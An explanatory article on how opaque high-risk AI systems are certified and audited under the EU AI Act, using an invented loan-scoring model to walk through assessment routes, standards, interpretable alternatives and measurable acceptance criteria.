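# Certifying and auditing high-risk AI systems whose workings are opaque

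## Why opaque high-risk systems need outside proof

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan or a job, which treatment a patient receives and when a machine has to stop. Systems whose errors can harm health, safety or fundamental rights are usually called high-risk, and laws like the EU AI Act set strict requirements for them. Many high-risk systems are also black boxes, meaning people can observe their outputs but not their reasoning, either because nobody can work it out from the parameters (the numbers set in training) or because the owner withholds it. Certification and auditing provide evidence about such a system to people who did not build it and have no particular reason to take the builder's word.

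### A loan model and who can see into it

Take an invented lender in the EU that handles 100,000 loan applications a year and licenses a scoring model from a software supplier. The model takes in 300 facts about each applicant, such as income, past arrears and time in the current job, and returns an estimated probability of default. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate lies above a cut-off. Inside the model are 500 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in one of up to 32 numbers, and the score comes from adding up the 500 results. That makes up to 16,000 fitted end values. (Every figure here is invented.)

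Under the AI Act, the supplier is the "provider", the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The lender is the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. An applicant is an "affected person", someone the system helps make decisions about.

The supplier has the code, the training data, the parameters and the record of earlier versions that failed, but it does not see how the lender's staff treat a borderline score. The lender has its applicants' data and scores, and a few years later it knows which borrowers repaid, but its contract gives it no access to the parameters or the training data. The regulator starts with the documents it receives and can demand more within its legal powers. A refused applicant has a copy of the form, a refusal and perhaps a sentence of reasons.

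### Who examines and who attests

Four terms for checking such a system sound alike and involve different bodies.

| Term | What it is | Who does it | In the invented loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria | The organisation's own auditors, or outside ones | The lender's auditors compare scores with repayments |
| Conformity assessment | The procedure that establishes whether a system meets specified requirements | The provider or an outside body, depending on the law | The supplier checks the model against the AI Act |
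| Certification | A written statement that a system meets specified requirements | An independent certification body | A testing company certifies version 4 of the model |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certification body is competent | A national accreditation body | The accreditor examines the testing company and never looks at the model |

Where EU law requires an outside conformity assessment, a notified body designated by a member state carries it out. The requirements often come from harmonised standards. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) explains that European standards organisations write these at the European Commission's request to give companies and auditors technical details to check against. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to conform with the law.

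The terms are used more loosely than the table suggests. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) also counts a company's attestation of its own product as certification, though it notes the conflict of interest. Audits are internal or external depending on who carries them out. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders have little trust in internal audits, partly because organisations do them in different ways and rarely publish what they find.

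A certificate can cover an organisation's management system or a particular product. ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI, cover the management system: who is responsible, which procedures exist and whether staff follow them. If the invented supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a buyer has grounds to believe that the supplier has a procedure for testing its models, but still has no evidence that version 4 ranks applicants well. For that, the buyer needs a product certificate, which applies to a particular system and normally to a particular version of it.

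### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

An inspector of ordinary software can go through the source code, because a programmer wrote the decision logic there. In machine learning, as Brajovic and colleagues put it, the developer specifies only the framework of the model and the rest comes from data. A traditional credit scorecard shows how much this matters. It is usually a logistic regression, which computes the probability of default as

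p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ)),

where each x is a fact about the applicant and each β a fitted weight. These weights come from data too, but there are few of them, and an inspector can see at once that more past arrears raise the estimate. The invented loan model has no such list. The effect of an extra €500 of income depends on where it falls in hundreds of trees, and so on the applicant's other answers. The inspector could trace one applicant's score by hand, with patience, and would learn rather little about the next applicant.

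The training data are a second obstacle. If the supplier trained the model on borrowers from years of low unemployment, it can still be wrong about applicants in a recession, even if the code has no errors. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) lists this mismatch between training data and later use among the unsolved problems of certification, and notes that developers often assume the two match without checking.

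Behaviour can also change while the code stays the same. If the supplier retrains the system on newer loans, its parameters change, and so does its decision rule, but comparing the two code versions shows no difference. Even with frozen parameters, the error rate changes when different kinds of people start applying.

Winter and colleagues, from the University of Linz and TÜV Austria, which sells certification, propose examining the data and learning method used to produce a model instead of trying to interpret the trained model line by line. They would also test the model on representative data. They limited their 2021 scheme to the lower two of four levels of criticality because the higher levels needed more research and field experience.

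Such changes are routine. Organisations build, release, monitor and update models in a cycle, using practices and tools known as MLOps (machine learning operations). The supplier in the example collects past loans with their outcomes, cleans the data and sets some aside for testing. It trains several candidate models on the rest, compares them on the test loans and releases the best one to the lender as a numbered version. The lender's systems then feed it live applications, while monitoring software tracks the inputs, the scores and, after a long delay, the repayments. When these show drift, meaning that applicants have changed or that the same facts no longer predict repayment as they did, the supplier retrains on fresh data and the cycle starts again.

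### Complexity and secrecy

The loan model is opaque for two separate reasons: it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, and it is proprietary. Rudin (2018) draws this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because it is proprietary. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if its owner published it.

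Winter and colleagues deny that learned models are black boxes at all. They argue that a developer can reproduce every numerical operation, and that a model is closed to users only because somebody has restricted access. They concede that there may be too many operations for a human to understand the process as a whole, so the dispute is partly about what "black box" means. The difference between secrecy and incomprehensibility still matters in practice, because a contract or a law can quickly end secrecy without making the model understandable. Giving the invented lender all 16,000 end values would leave it about as puzzled as before, although its engineers could then run tests that they cannot run now.

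### The case for certification

Cihon and colleagues argue that outside proof is needed because suppliers know more about their systems than outsiders do. Some qualities of a product, which they call credence attributes, can be discovered only through many observations or at great cost. Bias is an example, because a rejected loan applicant sees only one decision, which cannot show whether the lender refuses one group more often than that group's repayment record warrants. Other qualities, which they call Potemkin attributes, stay hidden from outsiders however long they observe the product, such as how thoroughly the supplier tested the model before release. An assessor with access to the records can establish both kinds once for everyone who lacks the data or the skill.

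Bad products usually lose customers, but this corrective works poorly here because applicants did not choose the scoring model and cannot switch to another. The lender's records also don't reveal which applicants it wrongly rejected. A loan that it should have refused shows up as a default, but a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay and show that the score was wrong. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the applicant may have lost a house purchase or a business for good.

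A supplier earns more if buyers believe its model is better than it is. Rudin describes a broader conflict of responsibility, in which companies profit from predictions without necessarily answering for individual errors. For example, a prisoner can serve extra years because of a typing mistake in a risk form, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

Cihon and colleagues gather evidence on whether certification changes behaviour, mostly from older fields. Companies with an ISO 14001 certificate for environmental management are more likely to have the corresponding practices, and companies with those practices perform better environmentally. These are correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more willing to apply. The same literature describes certification failing because the certified object does not meet the criteria, or because the criteria do not serve their purpose.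 To prevent the first failure, the studies support repeated assessment by independent assessors who collect their own evidence, since an applicant's paperwork can be misleading.

### Using interpretable models instead

A lender could avoid much of this by using a model that people can read instead of a black box. Rudin argues that developers should build such models from the start for high-stakes decisions, and calls it a myth that they must be less accurate. When data are structured and variables are meaningful, as in loan files, simple and complex methods often perform about equally. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS with its 130 or more factors. Complexity also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least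 one mistake.

Readable models can even perform better over a whole project. In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped researchers find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved performance significantly.

The accuracy the invented lender would lose depends a good deal on which readable model it picks. Accuracy is commonly measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer (0.5 is chance). *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports results on Taiwanese default data that put plain logistic regression about 0.056 below XGBoost, a popular program for building sums of trees.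 Additive models, which learn a separate curve for each variable and add the curves up, do better. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), such a model reached 0.900 against 0.917 for the black box, a difference of 17 correctly ordered pairs in every thousand.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader comparison, covering 51 datasets. Its ratings imply that LightGBM, another tree-summing program, beats the explainable boosting machine, a leading additive model, in about 80% of pairings and linear models in about 97%. The differences in error are less extreme than these win rates. On average, the best method on each dataset had an error 8% below LightGBM's, 14% below the additive model's and 31% below the linear model's.

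These results cast some doubt on the claim that no trade-off exists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of additive models as strong evidence for that claim, but its own study of 216 datasets compares readable methods only with one another. For yes-or-no predictions such as default, it found that no readable method was consistently best and that a dataset's characteristics did not show in advance which would be, so the lender would have to try several. Meanwhile, the most accurate methods are becoming harder to read. TabPFN-3, a pretrained model that needs no tuning for the task, ranks first in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), although its lead in predicting default is small.

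Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, offer the most direct reply to Rudin because they compare banning complex models with auditing them. They trained a tree-based model to predict repayment from about 300,000 US credit-card files with 518 variables. Without restrictions, the lender in their simulation approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a linear regression on five variables reduced the gap to 1.8 points but raised the prediction error by 18%.

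In the audited version, the regulator picks five variables, regresses the complex model's scores on them, and accepts only a model whose coefficients match set values. When the variables were chosen because they predict group membership, the gap nearly disappeared and the error rose by only 10%. The audited complex model had a smaller gap and a lower error than the simple one, while the unaudited complex model had the widest gap. However, the simple model was a weak comparison. A good additive model using all 518 variables, which the study did not include, might have removed much of the audited model's advantage.

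Nor does a partly readable model escape the need for tests. Kanziga and colleagues add a tree-based correction to a logistic scorecard and measure, for each person, the share of the prediction that comes from the readable part. If the scorecard gives 0.20 and the correction adds 0.05, that share is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. On the Taiwanese data the hybrid matched XGBoost, but only 6.3% of cases had a readable share of 90% or more. On survey data from four East African countries, the predictions for people with at most primary schooling fell into the least readable group 32 percentage points more often than those for people with more education. (The outcome there was owning a bank account, so the figure may not carry over to loans.)

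For loan scoring, a good interpretable model seems to lose so little accuracy that anyone who prefers a black box should have to demonstrate the gain in accuracy. Under Rudin's milder proposal, sellers of black boxes would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, so the hypothetical lender would know this before signing. If the lender then chose the interpretable model, it could see how much weight each variable carries. It would still have to test whether the training data resemble its own applicants and whether the errors fall more heavily on some applicants than on others.

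## Finding the assessment route that applies

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended use, not by how hard it is to understand, so the legal route is the same whether the invented lender chooses a readable model or a black box. The supplier has to establish whether its system is high-risk, which part of the Act makes it so, and who must assess it. Several of the answers changed in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act.

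### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers products regulated by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The system must be one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

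No Annex I law covers loan-scoring software, so the supplier turns to Annex III. Point 5 includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, as the invented model does. The Act exempts fraud detectors from this point, and a model that scores only companies would also fall outside it.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts applicants' payslips by month might qualify. The loan model cannot qualify because it profiles applicants, and the exemption never covers profiling. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal data to judge matters such as someone's economic situation.

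A provider that relies on the exception has to document its reasoning before release and enter the system in an EU database. Under the EU's amending regulation, that entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's grounds or the countries where it sells the system. The public can still see which condition the provider invokes, but only the authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III, but postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the classification rules, the technical requirements and the providers' duties, but not the articles on assessment procedures. Those articles have formally applied since August 2026, but have no practical effect while nothing counts as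 high-risk.

The Act will apply to systems already on sale before the deadline only once their design changes significantly. A single sale before the deadline extends this exemption to every later copy of the same type and model. If the invented supplier licenses version 4 to its first customer in November 2027, it can go on licensing version 4 to other lenders for years without a conformity assessment. This gives suppliers a reason to release models just before the deadline, and it could leave many opaque systems now in use unassessed for a long time. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed date by which they must comply, 2 August 2030.

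### Self-assessment under Annex VI

Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) shows which of the article's procedures apply to each kind of system. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body. The table below gives the routes after the amendment.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Procedure | Duties apply from |
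|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as lending and hiring | The provider | Internal control (Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Annex VI or Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
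| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Usually a notified body | The product law's procedure, plus the AI Act's requirements and parts of Annex VII | 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles, aircraft and now machinery | Whoever the product law names | The product law's own procedure | Depends on the product law; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

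The loan model belongs in the top row, so the supplier assesses it without a notified body. Annex VI requires three checks:

- The supplier's quality management system has to meet Article 17, which covers matters such as design, testing and data.
- The technical documentation has to show that the model meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management and data quality to human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
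- The supplier's actual development process, and its plan for monitoring the model after release, have to match that documentation.

Suppose the invented supplier's documentation describes a separate set of test loans, but its files show that engineers also trained the system on some of them. The assessment should fail, but only the supplier's own staff are in a position to notice the overlap.

Lawmakers chose self-assessment because professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, and the risks in Annex III are different. The Act's recitals describe the limit on outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can extend Annex VII to the other Annex III uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block.

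For now the supplier could not get a notified body's certificate for version 4. Notified bodies may assess only the types of system for which a member state has designated them. The amendment added a list of these types, with codes for regulated products and biometrics but none for lending. The supplier could still pay a testing company for a private certificate, which might persuade buyers but would not replace the supplier's own assessment.

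Internal control is weak because it happens only once. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the continuing surveillance that a notified body carries out under Annex VII. This matters for a model whose error rate can rise when the mix of applicants changes. The authorities can demand the documentation later, but by then the lender may have been using the model to refuse applicants for months.

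The duty to assess can also move from one company to another. If the lender put its own name on the model, it would become the provider and would have to assess something it did not build. Under the amended Article 25, it could then expect the supplier to provide adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the next size up, known as small mid-caps, may supply the technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission has to produce. The invented supplier, with 90 employees, would probably qualify, but its model would still have to meet the same requirements.

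### Biometric systems and the notified body

Biometrics are the only Annex III use for which the Act provides an outside assessment. The category covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions, but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Comparing an applicant's face with the photo on an identity card would not make the invented lender's software high-risk, but inferring the applicant's emotions during a video call would.

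A provider of biometric software may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards for the Act's technical requirements, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The idea is that a detailed public standard leaves the provider less room to judge its own work generously.

Under Annex VII, the notified body first examines the provider's quality management system and then the AI system's technical documentation. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it can run its own. If the AI system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then monitors the quality management system through periodic audits and, where necessary, further tests of the AI system. The provider pays for the assessment and monitoring, and Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the reliance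 on private assessors paid this way.

The amendment added a special case for biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (a large model usable for many tasks). If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment but must delegate the work to a notified body.

### The first harmonised standard and ISO/IEC 42001

A finished harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it first reviews the standard and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the reference.

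One AI standard, EN 18286:2026, has had its reference published in the Official Journal. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the standards bodies that wrote the standard, announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the reference took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard acquired legal force then, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives October as the month it was published.

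The other standards for high-risk systems are late. According to the same briefing, the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, a deadline it later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates, and in October 2026 they were still working on every standard except EN 18286. There are also complaints about how these bodies work. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

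EN 18286 covers Article 17, so a hypothetical loan-model supplier that follows it can presume that it passes the Annex VI check on quality management. The supplier cannot rely on the standard to presume that its model is accurate or its training data are suitable. It may still assess itself without standards for those requirements, but it must devise and defend its own way of showing that the model meets them. A provider of biometric software, however, would need a notified body unless more standards or common specifications arrive in time, because no listed standard yet covers the technical requirements.

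An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the same presumption. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard stayed out of the harmonised set because the AI Office said in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the final Act. A certified company may well have much of the necessary organisation in place, but it has to check this against Article 17 point by point.

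Neither standard certifies a product. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor at the invented supplier might read the procedure for approving a retrained model, pick ten past releases and check that the right person signed each one. If all ten signatures are there, the supplier passes on this point, even if one of the approved models was poor.

The rules for certifiers reflect this difference. Bodies that certify management systems follow the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, and bodies that certify products follow ISO/IEC 17065. Jacobs and colleagues write that accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not make a body competent to assess technical systems. A buyer can therefore learn a good deal about an AI certificate by asking which of these accreditations it was issued under.

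### AI inside regulated products

When AI is part of a product in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in that product's own law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Most of these laws draw on a common set of EU procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. In module B, a notified body examines a product's design and often a specimen, and another module then covers production. In module G, the notified body examines each unit, and in module H, it approves the manufacturer's quality system. Annex VII of the AI Act closely resembles H1, a stricter version of H that adds a design examination.

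Jacobs and colleagues found module H1 only in the product laws on lifts and cableways. Other products go through procedures that lawmakers designed without AI in mind. For example, a hypothetical gas boiler might use a learned model to monitor the flame and cut off the gas when something looks wrong. The notified body can examine the boiler's design under module B and later check that the boilers leaving the factory match it. These checks suit a valve, whose behaviour changes little from year to year, but they give the notified body little information about what the manufacturer will do if the model starts to misread flames in old chimneys.

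They argue that a one-time examination of a black box, or of a system that keeps learning, is inconclusive unless someone also examines the organisation behind it. The original Act did not require an audit of the provider's quality management for a product that went through modules B and C. The Commission proposed adding this audit, but its draft also removed the clauses on examining the technical documentation and testing the system. A product under module H could then have passed without anyone testing the AI itself.

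The final amendment avoids both gaps. The amended Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system, restores the clauses on documentation and tests, and adds the surveillance rules of Annex VII. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* went to press when only the Commission's draft was available, so its criticism on this point no longer applies to products in Section A.

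The paper's criticism of the classification rules still applies. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment, and legislators based that requirement on the dangers of the product without AI. If adding AI makes a previously harmless product dangerous, the AI Act may not classify that AI as high-risk. The paper's most worrying example is custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Medical device law exempts this software from outside assessment because it is custom-made and not implanted, even where a mistake could kill, so the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it either.

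The amendment narrowed the category further. AI used only for purposes such as convenience, performance or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI in a product is also not high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment only for risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

Machinery no longer follows this route. The amendment moved it to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's assessment rules do not apply directly. The Commission must now add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's provisions on quality management and monitoring, but they will be checked under machinery law's procedures, which include modules B and C. The gap that lawmakers closed for other products could therefore reopen for machines, depending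 on how the Commission drafts the requirements.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that AI in such products should still count as high-risk, and the amended text supports their reading. Manufacturers can still assess these high-risk products themselves if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements and the manufacturer has applied them. Only EN 18286 is listed, so no manufacturer can yet meet that condition through standards.

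Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes, who co-wrote the article, believe that the procedures for certifying AI largely exist already. The article supports this view with regard to the requirements for assessors. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for assessors under Annex VII and most of the product procedures, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 with additional product knowledge for most uses of module H. The article concludes that these requirements suit AI well, although they were not written for it. But assessors also need criteria to measure a system against. Most of these do not exist, and the article leaves open how far standards can turn requirements about fundamental rights into technical ones.

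The amendment is meant to make existing assessors available quickly. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess AI in those products if they meet conditions on independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Once a system has passed, the remaining steps under the AI Act are much the same on every route. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which names the system, states that it meets the Act and lists any harmonised standards used. Because the invented loan model processes personal data, its declaration must also state that the model complies with data protection law. The provider accepts legal responsibility for the declaration by signing it, and must keep it for ten years.

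The supplier then adds the CE marking, which manufacturers put on products from toys to lifts to declare that the products conform with EU law. Software can carry the marking digitally, for instance on a screen that users can easily reach. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The loan model's marking has no number, so an informed buyer can infer that nobody outside the company has assessed the model under the Act. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that the marking does not protect providers from product liability.

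Before release, the supplier registers itself and the model in the EU database. The amendment kept this duty for high-risk systems and shortened only the entries for systems that use the Article 6(3) exception. A refused applicant who knows the model's name could look up its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use, but not the technical documentation behind the declaration.

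The lender must assess the model's impact on fundamental rights before using it, because the Act requires this of deployers of credit-scoring systems even when they are private companies. This duty is separate from the conformity assessment, and the lender can fulfil it without seeing the model's parameters. Where the lender's data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the amended Act lets the lender refer to that document. The lender does not have to register, since only deployers that are public authorities do.

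### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 and cover the developer, whereas the EU procedure covers a particular system and, for most Annex III uses, leaves the assessment to the provider. The invented supplier builds no frontier model, so SB 315 would not apply to it, however many applicants its scores affected.

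## Turning legal requirements into criteria a system can fail

The hypothetical supplier must assess its own loan model against the AI Act, but the Act does not specify how good the model must be. Article 15, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". The supplier could declare that its model meets both requirements, and nobody could prove it wrong. It therefore needs acceptance criteria, which are measurable pass-or-fail conditions, each with a threshold fixed in advance.

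### What the law and the draft standards leave open

In statistics, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly, to mean how well a system does the job its provider intends. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) shows why the statistical measure would be a poor substitute, citing a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well by never detecting it. Similarly, if 90% of the invented lender's applicants would repay, a model that approved everyone would be 90% accurate.

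A provider must decide which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to test on and where to set the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each decision involves a value judgment, because it determines which errors matter and who suffers from them. The Act requires the provider to list its metrics, justify them and state the accuracy for particular groups, but the provider chooses the figures. In April 2026 the researchers knew of no guideline or court decision that settled what level of accuracy was appropriate.

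The standards in preparation will probably not settle it either. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Work on a separate accuracy standard, Part 4 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, began only on 4 August 2026. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a draft standard on bias opened for public comment in October.

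*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's duties into eleven groups, breaks each group into smaller requirements and attaches methods for checking them. Some methods are controls, such as confirming that a person can override the system, and others are tests. For accuracy, the paper proposes a calibration test, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. Of every 100 loan applicants with a predicted default risk of 10%, about 10 should default. The method does not specify whether 12 would be close enough, and Buscemi and colleagues accept that others could divide the Act's duties differently.

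### From a phrase to a pass rule

The table below takes one phrase of the Act all the way to a rule for the loan model. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Choice for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Legal phrase | "Appropriate level of accuracy" |
| Harm | The lender refuses people who would have repaid |
| Metric | Wrongful refusal rate: the share of creditworthy applicants (those who would repay) whom the model refuses |
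| Threshold | At most 9% |
| Test population | A random sample of recent applicants, including people whom the previous model would have refused |
| Pass rule | The upper confidence bound, a limit that allows for chance in the sample, is below 9% for all applicants together and for each listed group. Otherwise the supplier does not release the model |

This metric is not enough on its own, because a model that approved everyone would never wrongly refuse anybody. The supplier therefore adds a second criterion, that the model must refuse at least half of the applicants who would default. The supplier could combine the two into a single score, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this makes the priorities harder to see. An excellent result on defaults could then offset thousands of wrongful refusals, and readers could not tell from the score.

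Both rates also depend on the cut-off, which the lender chooses. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that moving the cut-off can make a credit model look more or less fair, even though its scores stay the same. A lender might move the cut-off simply to take less risk this year. The supplier therefore has to state a permitted range of cut-offs in the instructions for use and test the model across that range.

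The test population is hard to obtain because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender can approve a random sample of applicants who pass a basic affordability check, whatever their score, and wait to see who repays. This is expensive and slow, and some of those borrowers will get into debt they cannot repay. The alternative is to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, but the test result is then only as reliable as the estimate.

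The sample also needs enough people from the relevant groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers often balance a test set one characteristic at a time. A set with the right share of women and the right share of people over 60 can still contain very few women over 60, so the model could perform poorly for them without anyone noticing.

The supplier sets the threshold at 9% because the best readable model it could build wrongly refused that share of creditworthy applicants in an earlier year. There is no obvious reason to use a black box that does worse. If 90,000 of the 100,000 annual applicants would repay, the threshold allows up to 8,100 wrongful refusals a year, and each percentage point means 900 people. The performance of whatever a new system replaces is a natural starting point for a threshold, but it is not always the right level. In the melanoma example, software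 that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be useful even if it is less accurate.

Robustness needs its own criterion. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) quote a definition from a technical report that the European standards bodies have adopted, under which a robust system maintains its performance in any circumstances. No system could meet that literally. They suggest that a provider first specify what must remain stable and under which disturbances. For the loan model, the supplier might require that the wrongful refusal rate rise by no more than one percentage point when 1% of application form entries contain typing mistakes. A sudden rise in unemployment would need a separate test, since a model that copes well with typing mistakes can still perform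 badly in a recession.

### Who sets the threshold, and when

The Act leaves the threshold to the provider. The draft standard on risk management makes management responsible for the policy for setting such criteria, which at least takes the decision away from the engineers who want their model released. But the provider's managers also want the model to pass, since they earn nothing from one that fails. The lender loses more from a default than from a wrongful refusal, which loses it only the profit on one loan, and applicants have no part in the decision.

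It would be better if a regulator or public standard set a minimum and the supplier set its own stricter limit after consulting the lender and people who can speak for applicants, such as debt advisers. Until a public minimum exists, someone outside the development team should at least have to approve the figure.

Whoever sets the threshold must do so before the test. Article 9(8), on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose the loan model's wrongful refusal rate is 9.6%. A supplier that had not committed to 9% beforehand could set the threshold at 10% and write a reasonable justification for it.

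Choosing the metric afterwards has the same effect. Suppose a poor model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the supplier runs ten independent tests and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A dated record of the criterion lets an outsider check that it was set before the tests. A supplier that later finds the threshold unreasonable can change it, but should explain why and test the model on fresh data.

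### Governance-as-Code

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 pass-or-fail criteria that software checks automatically. Paul and Nandy designed the method for generative AI, such as chatbots, where the requirements are hardest to apply because the same question can produce different answers. The checks run in the pipeline a company uses to build and release software, and each one produces a record that names the relevant article of the Act, so an assessor can search the evidence by article.

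| Module | Criteria | When it runs | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Lineage | 7 | Before deployment | The provider of the underlying language model has published a summary of its training data |
| Risk Registry | 8 | Before deployment | A change in the chatbot's document collection triggers a reassessment |
| Robustness Testing | 9 | At the point of release | The system resists the required share of attacks |
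| Output Monitoring | 5 | At the point of release | Answers do not change with the user's implied demographics |
| Oversight Hooks | 7 | In operation | Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval |
| Audit Logging | 7 | In operation | Nobody can alter the logs unnoticed |

Some modules set different responses for different situations. Under the Risk Registry, certain changes trigger new robustness tests within four hours, and others trigger an additional manual review within 48 hours. If the system shows a new capability, the company has to repeat the whole conformity assessment. Under Oversight Hooks, staff approve irreversible actions in advance, review moderately risky ones afterwards and check only a sample of the rest.

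The criteria vary a good deal in what they prove. The check on the training-data summary shows that a machine-readable summary exists, but not that it is true, while the attack tests measure how the system behaves. A pass on all 43 criteria therefore combines evidence about behaviour with evidence that certain documents exist.

### The threshold rule

Paul and Nandy's rule for robustness uses three declared figures. The baseline is the pass rate that the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest fall from that claim that the provider will accept. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The rule is

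required pass rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerance).

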